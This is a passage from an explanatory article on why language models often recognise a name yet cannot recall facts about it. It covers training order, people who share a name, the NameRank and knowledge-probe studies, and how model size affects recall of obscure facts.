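A model's ability to recall a fact also depends on what else it trains on. In *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) trained three existing models, with about 3 to 4 billion parameters each, on biographies of 10,000 invented people and on questions and answers covering half of these people. Two-stage training used all the biographies first and the questions and answers afterwards, while mixed training shuffled them together.

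The team then asked about the other 5,000 people, whose facts had appeared only in biographies. Models given mixed training scored more than 38 percentage points higher than those given two-stage training, even though both had learned to reproduce the biographies. In an earlier comparison by Allen-Zhu and Li, models scored 88.6% after mixed training and 9.7% after two-stage training. Low frequency would not predict this gap, because the biographies stated these people's facts in both cases.

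To explain the difference, Zhang and colleagues compared a model's internal activity just before it produced an attribute in a biography with its activity just before it answered a question about the same attribute. Recall usually succeeded if the two were similar enough. For one attribute, 76% of cases were similar enough after mixed training, compared with 20% after two-stage training. The mixed-training model relied mainly on the person's name and the type of attribute, which a question also provides. The two-stage model relied on all the preceding text in the biography, most of which a question doesn't include.

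In this experiment, each biography had six sentences in a fixed order. Allen-Zhu and Li had found that models can use facts much better when the wording varies in training, so two-stage training might do less harm with more natural text. Web text also mixes statements with questions and answers. The problem therefore seems most likely for facts that appear in only one wording, such as a database entry copied across many sites, or that a developer adds in later training.

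### One name, several people

Suppose 3,000 documents contain the name "Anna Berg" but refer to 40 different people. Each Anna Berg then appears in 75 documents on average, and only a few of these might give her birthplace. The name appears as often as Marit Oskendahl's in the earlier example, so a model could recognise it just as readily while having learned very little about any of the people who share it.

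The most direct evidence comes from Li, who asked 140 models about 345 computer science researchers. Among researchers with similar citation counts, the models answered correctly for 22.6% of those with common East Asian surnames and 44.6% of those with uniquely spelled names. Eric Mitchell, who has an ordinary English name, led the work on a widely used training method and has about 15,000 citations, but only 57% of the models recognised him. Li notes that web pages about an "Eric Mitchell" mostly concern a film director and people in unrelated jobs.

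Errors in the citation data may explain part of this difference. Li found that the database credited some researchers with papers by namesakes in fields such as chemistry and medicine. These errors are more likely for common names and make researchers look better known than they are, which would exaggerate the effect. There may also be less English text about many of these researchers. Li and Shi found that models recognised computer scientists at American universities about twice as often as those at Chinese ones.

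Li and Shi included each person's role, institution and field in the question to specify which namesake they meant. A biography of the wrong person and a refusal both scored zero, so the scores don't show how often models confused two people. Both studies support the idea that sharing a name makes facts harder to recall, but neither measured whether a shared name activates a familiarity signal, so the idea that the name remains familiar is still an inference.

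Models can tell namesakes apart when the context identifies them. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, recorded five older models' internal activity at names in Wikipedia sentences. They gave each model every sentence twice and measured the second copy, so that the words after the name were already in the model's context. In Llama 2 7B, mentions of Georgia the country and Georgia the US state were mixed together at the input but formed separate groups by layer 8. A short question such as "Where was Anna Berg born?" provides no context for telling one Anna Berg from another.

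Without enough context, models tend to choose the more popular meaning of a name. In *To Know or Not To Know?*, Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024) tested six models on 49 names, such as Amazon, Tesla and Boeing, that could mean a company or something else. All the models could describe both meanings when told which one to discuss. The researchers then asked for a property that fits only one meaning, such as a founding year or a date of birth. The models chose the right meaning 85.4% of the time when it was the one they preferred and 74.5% when it was the other. Stating the type of entity raised these figures to 99% and 85.1%, although Mixtral, when asked about "a person Boeing", still answered that Boeing was a corporation.

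*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) reports that more frequent knowledge tends to suppress less frequent knowledge that shares the same context, which may explain this preference. If 2,900 of the 3,000 documents are about one Anna Berg, a model might give her birthplace even when asked about a different Anna Berg.

A model can also blend two people into one. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, asked models to write biographies for 500 names, shared by an average of 4.6 people on Wikipedia. Llama 2 13B wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer and the death year to a man who worked in American football. The models had Wikipedia passages to consult, so the mistake wasn't a failure of memory, but a model could plausibly merge people in the same way when it relies on what it has stored.

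### Finding the cause of one wrong answer

Suppose a model treats Marit Oskendahl's name as familiar but says she was born in Oslo, when she was born in Bergen. Five checks can help explain the error. The table shows what we would expect to see from each cause in a simple case.

| Cause | Count of the fact | Reworded question | Reversed question | Answer from options | Question with details that exclude namesakes |
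|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too rare to store | Low | Wrong | Wrong | No better than chance | Wrong |
| Stored but hard to recall | Low or high | Sometimes right | Sometimes right | Usually right | Sometimes right |
| Learned in one direction | Low or high | Wrong | Right | Usually right | Wrong |
| Tied to one wording | High, but mostly copies | Right only if close to the original | Wrong | Unclear | Wrong |
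| Shared name | High for the name, often low for this person | Wrong | Often right | Often the namesake's answer | Right, if the model has stored the fact |

Counting how often the fact appears requires a model with open training data. A search for documents containing both "Oskendahl" and "Bergen" gives a first estimate, but someone should read a sample to see how many say where she was born. Counting how often "Oslo" appears beside her name is also useful, because the model may have learned a stronger association with that city.

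It is better to ask the question in several wordings than in one, including as an unfinished sentence such as "Marit Oskendahl was born in the city of". If the model can reason before it answers, it is worth testing both with and without reasoning. One correct answer among many is weak evidence that the model knows her birthplace, since Bergen is an easy guess for a Norwegian name.

A reversed question needs a single answer. If the missing fact is the title of a researcher's thesis, the model can be given the title and asked who wrote it. Asking who was born in Bergen won't work, because many people were. For a birthplace, the model can instead be asked yes-or-no questions in both orders, such as whether she was born in Bergen and whether Bergen is her birthplace. False versions with other cities would show whether the model simply tends to say yes.

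If the question is multiple choice, the wrong options should be cities of similar size in the same country. Shuffling the options controls for a preference for the first or last position, but not for a preference for Bergen itself, so a model that knows nothing about Oskendahl could still choose Bergen every time. Offering the same options for several invented Norwegian names tests for this preference. If the model picks Bergen for them too, its choice for Oskendahl is not evidence that it has stored the fact.

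The first check for namesakes is to search for other people with the same name and see whether the wrong answer is true of one of them. The second is to add her field and employer to the question. If the answer changes to Bergen, the model may have been confusing her with someone else, but the extra details could also have helped it recall a fact it had stored. Adding equally long but irrelevant details would help to separate these explanations.

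Several causes can apply at once. A model may fail to recall a rare fact about a person with a common name both because the fact is rare and because many people share the name. If the fact appears often in the pretraining data and the model still fails every other check, the next step is to test copies saved during training, which would show whether earlier versions could produce the fact and later ones could not.

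## Does the gap remain in the models of 2026?

Large models in 2026 still miss facts about names they recognise, although the facts they miss tend to be more obscure than those smaller models miss. The training text of leading models is rarely public, so researchers estimate an entity's frequency from citation counts, Wikipedia page views or the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover it.

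### One correct fact per name

Li and Shi's study, from July 2026, is the broadest of these. Their score, NameRank, covers 4,685 people, works and organisations. They tested 36 models, from small open ones such as Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each name, they gave the model a short description, such as a person's role, employer and field, and asked what else it knew. They told it to answer "unknown" if it did not recognise the name.

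Another model then compared each answer with a reference profile. An answer passed only if it contained a specific, correct fact that could not be inferred from the description. An entity's NameRank is the share of the 36 models whose answers passed. Made-up people and works scored about 0.01, so guesses almost never passed.

NameRank therefore measures minimal knowledge rather than mere recognition of a name. A model can get full credit for knowing one fact about a person, even if it misses almost everything else.

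Recent Nobel laureates in physics averaged 0.98, named machine-learning methods 0.92 and open-source software projects 0.87. Researchers with between 500 and 30,000 citations averaged 0.40, so about 14 of the 36 models could state a fact about a typical researcher in this group. Gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad averaged 0.12.

### Works and the people behind them

Li and Shi also compared ten works and companies with the people who created or led them. In seven of the pairs, more models recognised the work or company than the person. The table shows six of the pairs, including two exceptions.

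| Work or company | Its NameRank | Person | Their NameRank | Answers about the work or company that named the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tianshou, a machine-learning library | 0.78 | Jiayi Weng | 0.22 | 0% |
| LangChain, a toolkit for building AI applications | 0.94 | Harrison Chase | 0.75 | 22% |
| FlashAttention, a method for faster attention | 0.94 | Tri Dao | 0.72 | 54% |
| Datasette, a tool for publishing data | 1.00 | Simon Willison | 0.83 | 89% |
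| nanoGPT, code for training small models | 0.78 | Andrej Karpathy | 0.86 | 76% |
| Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company | 0.17 | Mira Murati | 0.78 | 100% |

The last column suggests how a model can recognise a name but lack a fact about it. About 28 of the 36 models recognised Tianshou, but none of the answers about it named its creator, Weng. This doesn't prove that the models couldn't name him, because the prompt didn't request this and required short answers.

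Li and Shi attribute this to people writing about a tool far more often than about its maker, which fits the frequency explanation. However, they inferred these frequencies from the models' answers and did not count documents. Tools also tend to have more distinctive names than people do.

Li and Shi then added the name of the work to the question about its maker. Across 11 pairs, the makers' average score barely changed (−0.01), and they conclude that a prompt cannot create recognition. But their scoring rule could hide a benefit, because a model gets no credit for repeating a name given in the question. Once the question about Weng mentions Tianshou, a model whose only correct fact about Weng was Tianshou would go from passing to failing, unless the reminder led it to produce another correct fact.

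### Citations, page views and lists of names

Citation counts explained about 22% of the variance in NameRank among 603 researchers. In Li's earlier study of 345 computer scientists, citation measures explained about 35%. That sample included many people with fewer than 100 citations, whom models almost never recognised, and a wider range of citation counts tends to strengthen the relationship.

Some of the remaining variation seems to come from named works. In Li's sample, models recognised researchers connected with a very popular software tool, or one with its own Wikipedia page, at least 86% of the time, regardless of the researchers' citation counts. Like a citation count, a tool's popularity is only an indirect sign of how often its maker's name appears in the training text.

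Page views predicted recognition better for news events. Li and Shi tested 258 events from 2021 to 2023 and found that first-year views of an event's Wikipedia article explained 39% of the variance in recognition. Recognition averaged 0.61 for the least-viewed tenth of events, which had about 2,400 views each, and 0.95 for the most-viewed tenth, which had about 3.3 million. Peak views mattered more than how long interest lasted, perhaps because most documents about an event appear while attention is highest.

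Being named in the training text is not enough for a high score. The DeepSeek-V3 technical report, published in December 2024, lists many contributors. Their average score was 0.01 in models whose training data ended before the report came out and 0.12 in later models. Scores for established researchers and other well-documented names rose by 0.35 between the same two groups of models, so the contributors' rise may reflect better models more than the report. A similar list in OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 produced no rise.

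A long list of contributors names many people but gives hardly any facts about each. These people would be good subjects for a study of familiarity without knowledge, but NameRank can't show whether models came to recognise their names.

### When a model claims to know someone

Li and Shi also tested whether asking a model directly could replace this kind of measurement. They gave GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 3,350 pairs of entities and asked each model which entity in each pair it knew more about. The models could also answer that they knew both equally well or recognised neither.

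Each model's choices produced a ranking of the entities, and any two models' rankings had a correlation of about 0.9. The rankings also correlated with the share of the 36 models that knew each entity, at 0.72 to 0.76. Among entities that a model knew, however, its ranking had almost no correlation with the quality of its own answers. This is the evidence for the conclusion, mentioned earlier, that self-report mostly reflects general fame.

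The lack of correlation with answer quality is weak evidence, because each entity had only one scored answer and some reference profiles were harder to match than others. Other results suggest that the models had some information about their own knowledge. When a model knew only one of the two entities, it chose that one 63% to 74% of the time and the other 9% to 14%. When the unknown entity was the more famous one, the model still chose it in at most 9% of cases, though each model had only 14 to 69 such cases.

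The three models claimed to know a made-up entity better than one they really knew only once in 684 comparisons. False claims were much more common in Wang and Song's study, where the three models saw each name alone and claimed to recognise between 5% and 20% of the invented ones.

The two studies differed in ways that could explain this. Li and Shi checked that web searches did not find their made-up names, provided descriptions and asked for comparisons. Wang and Song excluded only names shared with notable people. In all three models Wang and Song tested, names that borrowed a celebrity's surname led to fewer false claims than entirely invented names, so resemblance to a celebrity doesn't seem to be the cause.

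*PhantomBench* (2026) reports that models respond to nonexistent concepts much as they do to rare real ones. If the same is true of people's names, a model that claims to know invented names may also claim to know real people about whom it can recall nothing.

When models recognise the most famous people, they usually know basic facts about them too. Wang and Song took the 1,000 most-viewed biographies on English Wikipedia between October 2025 and October 2026, and removed five that did not describe individuals. Most of the remaining 995 people worked in film and television, sport, music or politics. The models recognised nearly all of them, and for those they recognised, they gave the right occupation 91% to 93% of the time, the right age group 97% to 99% and the right country of residence 87% to 88%.

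These questions were easy, with only 16 occupation categories, five age groups and six country options. Some of the errors about countries involved people born in one country and living in another. The results therefore show that the models know basic facts about famous people, but they don't measure how many finer details the models know.

The study's main experiment gave the models short texts about a person and told them to label only what each text supported. When a text named a celebrity but omitted their occupation, GPT-5.6 Luna supplied the occupation from memory 17% of the time. Across occupation, age and country, 354 of the model's 359 unsupported labels were true of the celebrity.

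### Using obscure facts to estimate a model's size

Li's Incompressible Knowledge Probes (April 2026, later revised) uses obscure facts to estimate the size of models whose developers do not disclose it. Storing an arbitrary fact, such as the year a museum opened, takes up some of a model's capacity, so the number of such facts a model can state correctly gives some indication of its size.

Li fitted a line to the results of 93 open models. With the constant worked out from his published estimates, it is approximately

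accuracy = 0.24 + 0.159 log₁₀ N,

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points. For a closed model, Li uses the line in reverse, starting from its accuracy and solving for N. GPT-5.5 answered 82.6% of the questions correctly, which implies about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 1.5 trillion to 15 trillion.

These estimates depend heavily on how the answers are scored. Two researchers who post as Sturb and LawrenceC checked the first version of Li's paper in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (2026). They found a scoring rule in the code that contradicted the paper, and judged about 9% of the questions ambiguous or wrong. Correcting both problems reduced the estimate for GPT-5.5 from about 10 trillion to 1.5 trillion parameters. Li agreed that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of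 closed models. His revised version uses simpler scoring and leaves out 89 questions.

Refusals also lower the scores, because declining to answer scores no higher than a wrong answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. At one of the harder levels, the newer model declined 85% of the questions and the older one 15%, so caution may explain much of the apparent loss of knowledge.

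Li found that newer open models recall no more obscure facts than older ones of the same size, and the finding held up in every check that Sturb and LawrenceC ran. In Li's revised analysis, accuracy at a given size rose by only about 0.1 points a month, which is not distinguishable from zero. Over a similar period, scores at a given size on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose by about two points a month. Better training has therefore improved reasoning much faster than it has improved recall of obscure facts.

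Li sorted the questions into levels of difficulty using six reference models, from one with 0.5 billion parameters to Gemini 3.1 Pro. The hardest level contains the questions that none of the six answered correctly. The computer scientists at this level had a median of 325 citations, compared with 6,859 at the third level. Most models tested answered some of the hardest questions correctly, but the median score was only about 8%, and the best models scored 22% to 28%. Some of the correct answers were probably guesses.

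GPT-5.5 answered 67% of the questions at the sixth level, while the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 17% without reasoning and 46% with it. Reasoning helped most models less, adding an average of 2.3 points across all levels, and did not help at the hardest level. This fits the earlier evidence that reasoning mainly helps models recall facts they have stored.

### Knowing one answer but not the other

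Even the strongest models can give the more common version of a fact and miss a rarer one. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Blind Men and the Elephant* with 1,094 questions to which sources give different answers. For example, one website gives Mother Teresa's birth date as 26 August 1910 and another gives 27 August. The team found these differences in web documents that a standard quality filter would discard, then checked that authoritative sources supported each answer.

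They asked 32 models the questions without letting them search. The three that most often gave both answers were Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. Each gave at least one documented answer, and no wrong one, for more than 97% of the questions, but gave both answers for only 50% to 52%. Larger models did better at both tasks. From the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 to the 397-billion-parameter version, the failure rate fell from 81% to 8.5%, and the share of questions with both answers rose from 1.7% to 32%.

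The team also counted how many documents in a web corpus supported each answer. Models were more likely to know at least one answer when more documents supported the common one. Whether they gave both depended more on how many documents supported the rarer one. These are correlations, and the corpus was not the models' own training text. A model might also know the rarer date but leave it out as a mistake.

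The facts were probably less obscure than their source suggests, because each answer also needed support from an authoritative reference such as Wikipedia. The low failure rates therefore don't show that these models know most long-tail facts.

### What larger models still miss

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* suggests that the largest models already store almost all the facts that appear on Wikipedia, so improving recall of those facts might help more than making the models larger.

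The pattern is different for facts that few documents state, even when the entity is well known. Li compared how often models knew various kinds of dates, adjusting for how many Wikipedia language editions covered each entity.

| Fact | Difference from the accuracy expected, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Founding year of a journal | +20 |
| Founding year of a university | +12 |
| Founding year of a museum | −10 |
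| Founding year of a sports club | −14 |
| Opening year of a bridge | −22 |
| Founding year of a town or other place | −31 |

Li attributes these differences to how often each kind of date appears in the training text. Citations give a journal's name with a year of publication, whereas a town's founding year may appear only in the history section of its Wikipedia article. He did not count how often these dates appear, and each row is based on only 20 to 60 questions.

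A model that doesn't know a date can also easily give a wrong one, because almost any year looks plausible. Models gave wrong years for 37% to 47% of the questions about dates, depending on the type of entity, but wrong answers to fewer than 1% of the questions about capitals.

Later training can reduce these errors without adding knowledge. On the three hardest levels, when GPT-4.1 did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer rather than declining at least 98% of the time. The smaller GPT-5 models gave wrong answers in 3% to 4% of such cases and declined the rest. Models that recognise a name but lack the fact may therefore differ in whether they hallucinate or decline to answer.

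Further increases in model size should help most with facts of intermediate rarity. Among the open models, a tenfold increase in size added about 30 points at Li's fourth level but only two at the hardest. If accuracy at each level follows an S-shaped curve, the hardest level should improve faster once models are large enough, but the open models tested so far are still on the flat part of the curve for that level. Until then, larger models will probably learn more of the main facts about moderately well-known people and places but still miss details that appear in only a few documents, such as the year a familiar town was founded.
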